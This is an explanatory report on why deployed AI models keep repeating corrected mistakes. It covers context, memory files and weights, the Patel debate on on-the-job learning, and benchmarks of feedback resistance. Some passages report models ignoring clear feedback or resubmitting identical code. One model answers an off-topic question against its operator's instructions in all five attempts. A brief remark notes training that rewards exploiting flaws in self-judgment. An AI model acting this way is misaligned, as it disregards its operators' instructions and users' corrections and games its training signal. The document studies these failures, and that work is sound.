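# Failure of deployed AI models to improve from experience and correction

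## What happens to a correction after a deployed model receives it?

A deployed AI model, meaning one that a developer has released to users, normally does not learn from the people who use it. A user can correct a mistake, get the right answer for the rest of the conversation, and see the same mistake the next day. Many products now reduce this problem with memory features, which carry some facts from one conversation to the next. It is harder to establish whether these features also make the model better at its work.

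Most of these models are large language models, which take in text and produce more text, one small piece at a time. A model's output depends on its input and its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run it on huge amounts of text and on practice tasks, compare its outputs with the ones they wanted, and adjust the weights slightly, many times over. Running the finished model doesn't change the weights, so they are the same after a million questions as they were before the first.

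Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order of events as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. New versions do arrive. A developer collects feedback, trains a successor, tests it and releases it. But training and use stay apart, and a conversation with today's model does nothing to today's model. (Outsiders can see little of how often developers swap in new weights, so a user who notices a change in behaviour often can't tell where it came from.)

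### One correction, step by step

Suppose someone gives an assistant a spreadsheet and asks for first-quarter sales. The assistant adds up January to March. The user replies that the company's financial year starts in April, and the assistant adds up April to June instead. Twenty minutes later, the user asks for the second quarter and gets July to September without repeating the correction.

The assistant appears to have learned something, and in a sense it has. A model bases each reply on its context, the text it receives as input, which includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the contents of any files it has opened. From now on, that context also includes the sentence about April. When material in the context changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, as here, researchers call it in-context learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu, Huang and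 colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test of whether AI systems improve over linked professional tasks, dates the broad demonstration of this effect to 2020, when language models adapted to new tasks from a few examples in their input.

The next morning the user opens a new conversation and asks for first-quarter sales again. This starts a new session (a session is one conversation or one run of the system on a job). Unless something puts the earlier text back, the context holds only the developer's instructions and the new question, with nothing about April, so the assistant adds up January to March. The correction was only in the earlier session's text, never in the model's weights, so this differs from a person forgetting.

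Sometimes the correction is lost before the session ends. Contexts have a maximum length, and long jobs fill them, particularly when the system is an agent, a model that acts in steps through tools such as a file editor or a command line. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the limit is 200,000 or a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), depending on the version, and every file the agent reads counts toward it. When a session grows too long, the software compacts it, which according to Anthropic means replacing the conversation with a structured summary. If the summary omits the sentence about April, the correction is gone. According to Anthropic's troubleshooting advice, one reason an instruction can disappear after compaction is that the user gave it only in conversation, and the remedy is to write it in a file.

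A model only takes in text and puts out text. Every model runs inside a harness, the software that builds its context, carries out its actions and manages any information kept between sessions. The sentence about April reaches tomorrow's session only if the harness stores it and then loads it.

### Where else the correction could go

A correction can be put in the context, in persistent state, or in the weights. The context is the easiest, since the user only has to type the correction, but it is also the least durable.

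Persistent state is anything that the system keeps outside the weights from one session to the next, such as notes, memories and saved procedures. A person or a program has to write it. In Claude Code, the user can write it in a context file called CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. Many other coding agents read a similar file called AGENTS.md. Anthropic suggests adding a line to CLAUDE.md when, for example, the agent makes the same mistake a second time or the user repeats a correction from the last session.

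The agent can also write notes for itself. Claude Code sorts these into four kinds, including "feedback", which covers corrections from the user and approaches the user has confirmed. The model saves only what it judges will be useful later and can't be worked out from the code, so some sessions produce no notes and a given correction may not be saved. The details go into separate topic files, which are listed in an index file. At the start of the next session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, and the model opens topic files only if it decides it needs them. A note about April can therefore be saved on disk but missing from the context when the model adds up the first quarter, in which case it has no effect on the total.

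Such a note stays until the user or the agent edits or deletes it. The agent's own notes apply only to one project on one machine, so a colleague using another laptop will have to make the same correction again. The team shares a project's CLAUDE.md along with the code, so corrections written there also reach colleagues' agents.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes several designs for ChatGPT's memory. The April 2024 version wrote memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something. A user who simply corrected the quarter might well have left no memory of the correction. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that writes memories from past chats without being asked, and the 2026 version uses a more capable form of it. OpenAI redesigned the system partly because memories go out of date. A memory that a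 user is in Singapore may be true when written but produce useless restaurant tips a month later if the user has left, so the newer system revises memories as time passes. A saved correction about a company's financial year would likewise cause errors if the company later changed that year.

Users have some control over what is saved as memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, temporary chats create no memories, but deleting a chat does not necessarily delete memories saved from it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, memories are off by default, and OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other checked-in documentation.

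Even a note that loads every time is only text in the context. Anthropic describes its context files as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. If two files give different start months for the year, such as January and April, the model may follow either. Someone who needs a step to happen every time has to have the harness run a command at a fixed point, whatever the model outputs.

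The remaining place to store the correction is the model's weights. If a provider hosts the model, only the provider can change them, and a user's correction can affect them only if the provider trains on it. OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on. By default it does not train on content from business, enterprise or education workspaces, and a correction about a company's financial year would probably be made in a business workspace. Even if the correction were included, it would be one line in an enormous body of training data, and the next release might not handle this company's quarters any differently. It would also be wrong for most other customers, who share the same weights and whose financial years start in other months.

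A lesson that does reach a model's weights lasts as long as that release, and possibly into its successors. It is harder to remove than a note, which a user can simply delete. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove one learned pattern from a model's weights. New training can also damage old abilities, because the same weights serve every task and adjusting them for new material can overwrite what earlier training put there. When the loss is substantial, it is called catastrophic forgetting, a finding the *Continual Learning Exam* paper traces to experiments by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989. This risk is one of several reasons, along with testing, cost and privacy, why developers don't update the weights between releases.

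A single piece of text can pass through all three places. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes a Codex feature that writes notes from captures of the user's screen and stores them as files on the user's device. A later session may copy the relevant notes into its context, and OpenAI may then use that content to improve its models if the user's settings allow it.

### The update formula

Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues put these possibilities into one line:

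(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and s for the persistent state. In the example, θ is the set of numbers that the finance department shares with every other user of the model, and s is the assistant's notes about this user, if any. The experience available for learning, e, consists of the question, the wrong total, the sentence about April and the corrected total that the user accepted. The update, U, takes the old weights, the old notes and the new experience and returns weights and notes for next time. It could be a model writing itself a note, a background job going through old chats, or a training run. The subscript n counts updates rather than messages, and one update can draw on many exchanges.

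If the weights stay fixed, the formula shrinks to Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). The notes may change and θ comes out as it went in. Applied to the sentence about April, the possibilities look like this:

| What happens to the correction | Weights (θ) | Persistent state (s) |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses it during the session and nothing saves it | Same | Same |
| The user or the model writes a note | Same | Gains a note |
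| The user later deletes the note | Same | Loses a note |
| The developer trains a new release on the chat | Different | Same, unless something also saved a note |

The top row is the odd one. The correction worked all afternoon, and between one session and the next neither θ nor s has moved. (When the paper's authors model an agent action by action they do count the live context as part of its state. From one session to the next, only the stored part matters.)

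Most products fall in the rows where only s changes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 14 coding products that had a documented way of retaining something across steps, sessions or tasks as of September 2026. Eleven of them update only assets, such as memories, skills and context. The other three also, or mainly, change how the harness organises the work. None publicly documents lasting changes to its weights from a user's own code, and the catalogue includes no product on the market that offers to change a customer's model based on that customer's corrections. This doesn't rule out private experiments. The catalogue also leaves out products that retain nothing, so it can't show how common memory features are.

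### Keeping a fact and getting better

The aim of these mechanisms is continual learning, which means lasting improvement from a sequence of experiences without losing earlier abilities. In older research on neural networks, the term meant changing the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* defines it more broadly for agents built on language models, allowing a change in θ, s, or both. People who disagree about whether today's products learn are sometimes using different definitions. An assistant with fixed weights and a folder of notes is not learning under the older definition, but it might be under the newer one if its later work improves.

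A product with a memory feature can carry a fact forward. The finance user who has a good note in place will get April to June tomorrow, as long as the note loads and the model follows it. But the product's work may not improve, because sₙ₊₁ in the formula need not be any better than sₙ. The model might have written down that all the user's clients start their year in April, so correcting one error would cause several new ones.

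Zhou and colleagues define a self-evolving coding agent as one that reuses stored lessons in later work and performs better than it did before the update under comparable conditions. They also distinguish a change in behaviour from an improvement. A note can change what an agent does next without improving the result, and an agent can retrieve a memory that repeats information already in its context.

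Developers' own tests of memory tend to be less demanding. OpenAI says that good memory in ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current over time. These are sensible criteria for a memory feature, and a note about April could meet all of them. But they do not measure whether the assistant's twentieth quarterly report is better than its first, or whether, after the problem with April, it checks which calendar a newly acquired subsidiary uses before adding up the numbers.

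## In what sense do models fail to learn the way a new employee does?

An employer expects a new employee's twentieth report to be better than the first. In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argued that language models don't improve like this, and that this failure was a large part of why big companies had not rebuilt their work around them. Researchers have since made similar complaints, and several people have replied that Patel is partly or entirely wrong.

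### Patel's argument

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours on small tools for producing his podcast. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can.) He wanted models to rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, pick out clips worth posting, and help write essays one passage at a time. These tasks ought to suit a language model because they are short, self-contained, and involve only language. He rated the models five out of ten, which he found impressive.

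Patel was bothered that practice didn't raise the model's rating. A user can keep rewording the model's standing instructions, but in his experience this produces nothing close to the way a human employee improves. His own editors became very good because they noticed a lot of small things, thought hard about what the audience responds to, and changed how they worked. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise, and that raw intelligence matters less.

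He finds that models can use correction within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows the model the result. After that, it can make good suggestions for the next paragraph, but he has to start again when the session ends.

In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, technology writer Daniel Miessler (2025) calls this a "Skill Issue" because he thinks it only happens to people who use the tools badly. He considers Patel's hundred hours very little practice, and suspects that Patel kept closing a chatbot and starting over when its built-in memory and personalisation features would have kept his preferences. Miessler is right that products could already carry some preferences forward by then. But Patel's essay also discusses Claude Code and its summaries of long sessions, so he had looked at more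 than browser chatbots. An assistant that remembers Patel's preferences may also still be a five-out-of-ten editor. Neither writer offers a before-and-after comparison of the work itself.

Patel's best-known argument against relying on notes is an analogy. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next pupil, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel argues that no pupil would play well, however good the notes became. In August 2026, he repeated the analogy in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* and added that AI can't do whole jobs as competently as people if it can only write text files from one session to the next.

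Patel's saxophone analogy seems too strong for some of the work an employee does. His pupils are all beginners, whereas a model starts each session with everything it learned in training. It is more like a professional saxophonist who reads a note about how a band ends its songs. A note can fully convey that the financial year starts in April, but probably not an editor's sense of which clip will make people laugh. How well the analogy fits a job therefore depends on how much of the work notes can convey, and that must vary between jobs.

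Patel allows that written summaries may suit software better than other work, because software is mostly text. Even there, he has seen Claude Code undo an optimisation that had taken effort to find, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it. A better summary would have prevented the error. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 post, argues that models are getting better at using such notes, and predicts that this improvement and longer contexts will make a modest kind of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Models still differ in how they handle irrelevant notes. In the post's example, Claude ignores one about an apple, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brings it up.

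### Could more training do it?

If notes can't convey a skill, a developer could put it into the model's weights by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller body of material. In one method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Patel objects that somebody has to build the practice tasks and the scoring for each part of the job, which nobody had to do for his editors.

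Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on the essay at Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). His best guess is that people learn on the job mostly by noticing, from a colleague's reaction or the result itself, whether something went well, and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning could use the same signals. He thinks this currently works less well for models because they judge their own work less reliably, especially when training rewards them for exploiting flaws in that judgment, and because they learn less from each example. He regards both as differences of degree and says both are improving. He thinks simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's podcast jobs, and that the obstacle is the lack of an easy-to-use feature for it.

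In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel recounts a dinner conversation that helps show where the disagreement lies. A biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides, then another for the lab's next small task, and so on through the hundred things a person does in a day.

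Greenblatt and Patel could both be right about the macrophages. Training could teach a model that one task, and the lab could still be better off with a person. The main question is whether training can become cheap and automatic enough to work from the few remarks a supervisor makes in a week. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could run the training loop itself. Patel considered something similar in his essay, with a model inventing practice problems from a user's general feedback, and thought it sounded really hard. For the podcast, at least, they could test this by fine-tuning a model on old transcripts paired with the editors' finished versions and checking whether it does better on new episodes.

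Greenblatt also doubted that failure to learn was the main limit on most useful work in mid-2025. He wrote that models working alone on software could not match a person given three hours, usually because they were poor agents or got confused. Models can now handle much longer jobs. If Greenblatt was right about the earlier models, failure to learn should matter more as those other weaknesses shrink.

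### Knowledge that nobody can supply in advance

Patel discussed on-the-job learning with three prominent researchers in autumn 2025, in the interviews *Richard Sutton*, *Andrej Karpathy* and *Ilya Sutskever*. All three think models lack something important, though they describe it differently.

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel that people become useful at work because they encounter "their particular part of the world". An employee learns what specific colleagues and clients like, rather than what the average person likes. Nobody could teach all of this beforehand because the world is too big, an idea Sutton calls the big world hypothesis.

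Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that people should think of an agent as an employee or intern, and that by this standard agents don't yet work. One of the faults he lists is that "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He compares a person's waking day to a context window filling up. He suggests that during sleep the brain distils some of that material into its equivalent of weights, a stage that models lack. He thinks each user might eventually have their own small set of weights.

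Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that even capable people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning continually. He imagines a future system as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. He said today's models generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning that what they learn in one situation helps them much less in another.

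One reply is that AI doesn't have to learn as people do. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026, quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who calls continual learning a "nerd snipe", a problem so appealing that it distracts people. He expects scaling up current systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

Patel himself set out a detailed version of this case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). Employers often say that new staff take six months or more to become worth their cost. Models already learn quickly from material in their context, so if six months of work fitted there, their weights might not need to change.

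His answer is partly about storage. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, holds about 320 kilobytes of working data for every token in its context. Training leaves a far smaller trace. The weights take up 16 bits each, and training covered 15 trillion tokens, so the space per token of training text is:

(70 × 10⁹ × 16) ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits

That is about 35 million times less. At 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes. Patel estimates that one hour of video uses a million tokens, so six months in an office would need far more storage. The numbers come from an old model, and Patel says researchers have several workable ideas for compressing the stored data. But he thinks compression is also part of learning. People at work keep a few useful insights and a general picture, and a complete record of every day might get in the way.

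Putting the lessons into the weights would compress them, but updating weights usually takes many more examples than one job provides. The models that do learn from use get around this by pooling users. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Javed gives the example of Tab, the code-completion model in the editor Cursor, whose developer updates its weights with data from many users at once. That doesn't help someone who wants to teach a model one specific thing. Javed wants to teach his own copy without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. (He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, so they have a stake in the argument.)

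People also disagree about how long a solution will take. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". He does not describe the evidence in the quotation. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In a comment at Dwarkesh Podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, gave even odds of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds by 2032. By 2026 he was sketching a system for the end of 2027 that would work beside a user for a week and, if the user approved, distil what it had learned into its weights.

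2026 is almost over, and judging by the coding products Zhou and colleagues catalogued, Douglas's prediction has not come true in the sense Sutton would accept. Whether notes and memories are a satisfying solution depends on how much they help with the work.

### Five claims to test

"Models don't learn like a new employee" combines at least five claims, and some could be true while others are false. An observer can test all of them without knowing whether a lesson is stored in the model's weights or in a file. They are also separate from the question of whether a model is worth paying for. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger quoted in Transformer, thinks models would have a transformational impact even if they never got continual learning.

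1. Errors survive correction in the same conversation. Sutskever described a case to Patel: a user points out a bug, the model agrees and introduces a second one, and when the user points that out, the model brings back the first. It would count against this claim if models that received clear, correct feedback nearly always fixed the error and didn't repeat it later in the session. Patel's experience with essays already counts a little against it.

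2. Corrected errors return in later sessions. To test this, someone could correct a model on Monday, open a new session on Tuesday with the product's memory features on, and set a task that invites the same mistake. They shouldn't mention the correction. If the mistake is as rare on Tuesday as it was after the correction on Monday, the claim is false for that product and that kind of mistake. A second run with memory off would show whether the memory deserved the credit. Miessler's reply implies that stated preferences, at least, should pass.

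3. Familiarity with a workplace does not build up. Patel offers a standard here: after six months, an AI video editor should understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. An agent with six months in a company would have to do that company's work better than a fresh copy of the same model, even when the copy can read all the company's documents. Otherwise the six months may have added nothing beyond what was already on file. There is another way for the complaint to lose its force, though. If the fresh copy could match an experienced employee after an afternoon's reading, the employer would have little reason to care.

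4. Performance does not rise over a series of related tasks. Give an agent twenty quarterly reports to write, and give the twentieth to a copy that hasn't seen the other nineteen. If the experienced agent reliably does better, the claim is false for that work. Comparing its twentieth report with its first wouldn't be enough, since the twentieth might simply be easier. Even a clear improvement might be much slower than a person's, so a test of the comparison with employees needs some employees doing the same series.

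5. Lessons do not carry over to changed situations. Sutton told Patel that training on one thing always affects what a network does elsewhere, but nothing in the usual training method makes the effect a good one. Suppose an agent has learned to recognise macrophages on one lab's slides, and the lab changes its stain. It would count against the claim if the agent kept what still applied, dropped what didn't, and needed fewer corrections than an agent starting from nothing. The test has to include lessons that have stopped being true, because an agent that applied every old lesson everywhere would do very well on a test where nothing had changed.

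In the first two cases a user supplies the lesson, but in the others the agent often has to find it. Nobody told Patel's editors most of what they learned, so a product that remembered all his corrections could still be worse than they are. Greenblatt's point about self-judgment matters most here, because an agent that can't tell a good clip from a dull one has nothing useful to write in its notes.

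## How often does an error survive correction in the same conversation?

The measured share of errors that survive correction ranges from almost 0% to about 85%. The lowest rates come from tests in which models were told which requirements they had missed and had up to four more attempts. The highest comes from a test in which coding agents received up to two reports of what was still going wrong in a program they were building. Most of the gap seems to come from how much information the correction contains and how hard the error is to fix.

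Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *RefineBench* that about a tenth of the 159,134 user queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, were requests for some kind of revision.

### Hints from a model that knows the answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models close to ideal conditions for taking correction. One model, the solver, answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a feedback model comments on the attempt, with access to the right answer and, where one exists, a full worked solution. The solver then tries again with the question, all its earlier attempts and all the comments in its context. This repeats until the solver gets the question right or has had ten rounds.

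The feedback has three levels. At the lowest, the solver is told only that its answer is wrong. At the middle level, the solver's own model is given the correct answer and writes comments. At the highest, a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes them. The comments can explain which step went wrong but may not reveal the answer, so a filter blanks out the final answer wherever it appears. In problems that multiply two five-digit numbers, the filter also blanks out the intermediate products, because the solver could otherwise just add them up to get the answer.

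The researchers compare each solver's score with a target accuracy, the score an ideal solver would get by making full use of the feedback. The target can be below 100% because some of the feedback is wrong or unhelpful. They give no formula for the target, but they refer to their classification of the leftover errors, which suggests they assume an ideal solver would have correctly answered all the questions still wrong after the last round, except those where the feedback was at fault.

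All five solvers stopped short of the target. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American school pupils, even the best were 15 to 25 percentage points below it, or about five to seven of the 30 problems. On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points. Scores usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. The solvers were versions of Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and Claude 3.7, from early 2025 or just before.

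Jiang and colleagues use the term feedback resistance for a model's failure to act on clear and correct feedback. They used another model, o4-mini, to classify why two versions of Claude 3.7 never got certain questions right on four of the tests. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of these errors to resistance, depending on the test and the version, and most of the others to bad feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. These percentages cover only the errors left at the end, so the 100% on AIME may describe only a few problems.

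"Resistance" is a strong word for some of these repeated errors. A solver that is told its third step is wrong may fail again because it can't do that step, even though it hasn't ignored the feedback. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 4 Scout names wheat as the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback is a long paragraph about finding "the initial crop that triggered the Green Revolution", and it never plainly rules out wheat. The model picks wheat again, as many people would after reading that feedback.

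The multiple-choice results are harder to attribute to a lack of knowledge. Each GPQA question has four options, so a solver that knew no science could still find the answer by its fourth attempt if it never repeated a rejected option. With the lowest level of feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached only 85.9% after ten rounds, which means it never chose the correct option on about one question in seven. The researchers report that models often stick to one or two options.

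The researchers found no clear cause for this resistance. It was not consistently related to the solver's initial confidence, the subject's familiarity (measured by Wikipedia page views) or the number of steps in the problem. Different solvers also mostly failed on different questions. Of the questions that at least one of three Llama models never got right, between 0.7% and 36%, depending on the test, were never answered correctly by any of the three.

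### Corrections that include the fix

People correcting an assistant don't usually hide the answer. The finance user who wants April to June, for example, says so. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) comes closer to that situation.

The study used 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then made four flawed versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. It swapped a cause with its effect, removed an essential detail, replaced a name or number with a similar wrong one, or reversed a piece of logic. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive users, so the command would delete all users. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual complaint, like one a user might type, that included the fix.

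A model then revised each damaged answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model that had the fix in its input checked whether the error was gone. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. It could find most of them by rereading, in other words, and the complaint cut the share it missed from 13.7% to 4.4%. On a smaller sample, it repaired 92.8% when the complaint named the problem without giving the fix, and 89.7% when the complaint was only that something was wrong. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, needed the help more. (The paper has two sets of figures for it, 77.9% against 42.7% in the text and 80.8% against 49.2% in a table.)

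The researchers also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The larger model fixed 89% of these problems when given the user's feedback and 70% without it, but these figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors. To test the automated checker, the researchers labelled some of the answers by hand and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two sets of labels match only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always match. It was 0.81 for the planted errors, which is good, and 0.24 for the real conversations, which is poor. Feedback probably does help in real conversations, since it also helped with the planted errors, but the 89% could be far from the true rate.

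The sample also excludes slightly more than half of users' feedback, because the researchers kept only feedback that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. They would have dropped the correction about April, because it is true of only one company, and they dropped requests such as "make it shorter" as matters of taste. Models may handle those complaints worst. *UXBench Pro* (2026) used a model of user satisfaction to score new responses to real failures. It rated 54.8% of them satisfactory when the original problem was a factual error, but only 32.8% when it was wordiness and 32.4% when it was formatting. Wordiness and formatting together made up over a third of the failures in that benchmark, and factual errors made up 6.8%.

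Another reason to treat the 95.6% as favourable is that Gemini 3 Flash was told to improve damaged answers that o3 had written, so it had no earlier position of its own in the conversation to stick to. Most users who try to correct a chatbot are disputing an answer it gave itself.

### Why automated judges preferred the wrong answer

Some earlier researchers had concluded that user feedback does little to improve revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the scoring was at fault. A common method is to have another model, the judge, pick the better of two answers to the same question. They used this method with Gemini 3.1 Pro judging revisions by Gemini 3 Flash. For the planted errors, the judge picked the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of pairs and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, with ties in the rest. For the real conversations, the figures were 55.4% and 32.5%.

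In some pairs, the feedback had led to a fix and the other revision still contained the error. A good judge would always pick the corrected answer, but this one did so in 54.6% of 205 such pairs with planted errors and in 34% of 215 such pairs from real conversations.

The judge saw the conversation and the two answers but not the user's complaint, so it had to find the error without help, which is also what made the repair hard. When Gemini 3 Flash judged revisions by the small Qwen model, it chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time if it could repair the error unaided and 72.2% of the time if it needed feedback. Style also seems to matter. A model revising without feedback often misses the error and tidies the wording or layout instead, and the judge tended to favor the tidier answer. A developer who measured corrections this way could easily conclude that they have no value.

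### Long lists of requirements

Lee and colleagues also tested models on 1,000 problems, from law exam essays to mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. An answer passed only if it met all of them. Before each new attempt, the model was told which requirements its last answer had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 18.7% of the problems on its first attempt, 81.7% on its second and 98.4% on its fifth. When models had to work out for themselves what to improve, none got much above 31%. When the researchers revealed only half of each checklist, models mostly fixed the requirements they were told about and kept missing the rest.

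Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that stalled in the *Feedback Friction* experiment, went from 8.4% to 93.3% on these problems, so its age can't fully explain the earlier result. Telling a model which requirement it missed often comes close to giving it the fix, whereas a hint about a competition problem leaves most of the mathematics to do. The newer GPT-5 started ahead of Claude, at 27.5%, but finished behind it, at 79%.

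Whether models from 2026 fix an error after feedback also depends on the task. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at each task, with feedback after each failure. By the end, the models had solved 93% to 100% of tasks that required following detailed instructions, but only 27% to 50% of tasks that called for specialist knowledge, such as reviewing a podcast against 18 ethics and safety requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 solved all of the instruction-following tasks and half of the specialist ones. Each model was tested on at most 30 tasks of each kind, so a single task changes a score by three percentage points or more.

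The same researchers varied what the feedback contained on the specialist tasks. They counted the requirements that the first attempt failed and checked how many the best later attempt had fixed. When the comments came from a critic that knew the grading criteria, models fixed 73.8%. When the critic didn't know the criteria, they fixed 36.8%, and when they learned only that the answer had failed, 34.4%. Models that simply started again, with no record of the first attempt, fixed 36.5%. On this material, then, an uninformed complaint was worth no more than asking again in a new conversation. (It was worth more in programming, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could often work out for itself why its code had failed.)

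Models can also drop a correct answer when a user questions it without saying what is wrong. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) found that the most effective way of questioning a wrong answer got it corrected 62.1% of the time on answerable questions. But when an open-ended query followed a correct answer, the answer stayed correct only 63.8% of the time.

Yen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 read 842 revisions and compare them with the feedback. It found that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it and 22% addressed none. In the programming tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. In another task, GPT-5.2 was acting as an adviser on side jobs and had instructions to decline off-topic questions, but it answered one about whether AI makes painting irrelevant.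 It was told that it should have declined, yet it answered the question in all five attempts and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions.

A model that addressed all the feedback could still fail, because its revisions sometimes broke something that had been right. This happened most often on tasks with many requirements.

### Coding agents whose users keep adding requests

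Programming makes that problem worse, since every change has to work with the existing code. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 61 tasks built from real software projects, with all the models running in Claude Code. Each task has two to eight stages. In a drawing program, for example, the user first wants a menu that creates connected shapes, and later wants the connecting lines to follow a shape when it moves.

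If the agent's work fails the hidden checks, the agent gets a report of the symptom, such as a line that stays behind when the shape moves. The report doesn't include the fix, the checks or any code. The agent gets at most two reports at each stage. After that, the next request arrives even if the work still fails, and the earlier requirements still apply.

Agents failed 733 stages on their first response and then received reports. They corrected 113 of these (15.4%), 95 after one report and 18 after a second. The rate ranges from 9.2% to 23.5% when recalculated with different mixtures of the software projects. The strongest model overall, GPT-6 Astra, recovered 7 of its 58 failed stages.

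A stage passes only if everything the user has asked for so far works, so one early fault that the agent doesn't fix can count as a new failure at every later stage. The 85% figure is therefore not the share of bug reports that agents ignore. The nine TypeScript tasks account for 354 of the 733 failures and only 14 of the recoveries. Without them, the recovery rate is about 26%. The recovery rate also covers only what the agent got wrong at first. GPT-6 Astra completed more tasks than Grok 4.6 but recovered a smaller share of its failed stages, possibly because the problems a stronger model fails at first are harder.

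Even so, the rate for single requirements is also low, with agents repairing 91 of 455 (20%) within two reports. After 19 of those repairs, another requirement was still unmet. Reports did help overall, as the share of finished tasks rose from 51.6% to 64.1% when reports were available. Some of that gain may be luck, because the runs with and without reports were separate. In 119 cases, a model failed a task without reports and completed it with them available, but in 57 of those cases it finished without receiving any.

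Feng and colleagues also kept checking features that had worked earlier. Of 642 such features, 73 (11.4%) later stopped working. GPT-6 Astra lost none of its 57, and Grok 4.6 lost 13 of 46. In one run, Grok repaired the first stage of a chat program after feedback, introduced a new error while working on the second, and left it there through the four remaining stages. Sutskever described a similar problem to Patel, in which fixing one bug introduces another.

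### What to expect from a current model

To make these results easier to compare, the figures below give the share of initially wrong answers that were still wrong at the end, calculated from the published scores with some rounding.

| Test | What the model learned | Corrections | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, planted errors | The fix | 1 | 4% |
| The same, smaller sample | Only that something was wrong | 1 | 10% |
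| The same, real conversations | Whatever the user wrote | 1 | 11% |
| Lee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 | Which requirements it had missed | 1 | 23% |
| The same | The same | 4 | 2% |
| Yen and colleagues, detailed instructions | Which requirements it had missed | Up to 4 | 0–11% |
| The same, specialist knowledge | Comments based on the grading criteria | Up to 4 | 50–76% |
| Jiang and colleagues, AIME, Llama 4 Maverick | Hints without the answer | Up to 10 rounds | About 33–41% |
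| Feng and colleagues, coding agents | The symptom | Up to 2 | 85% |

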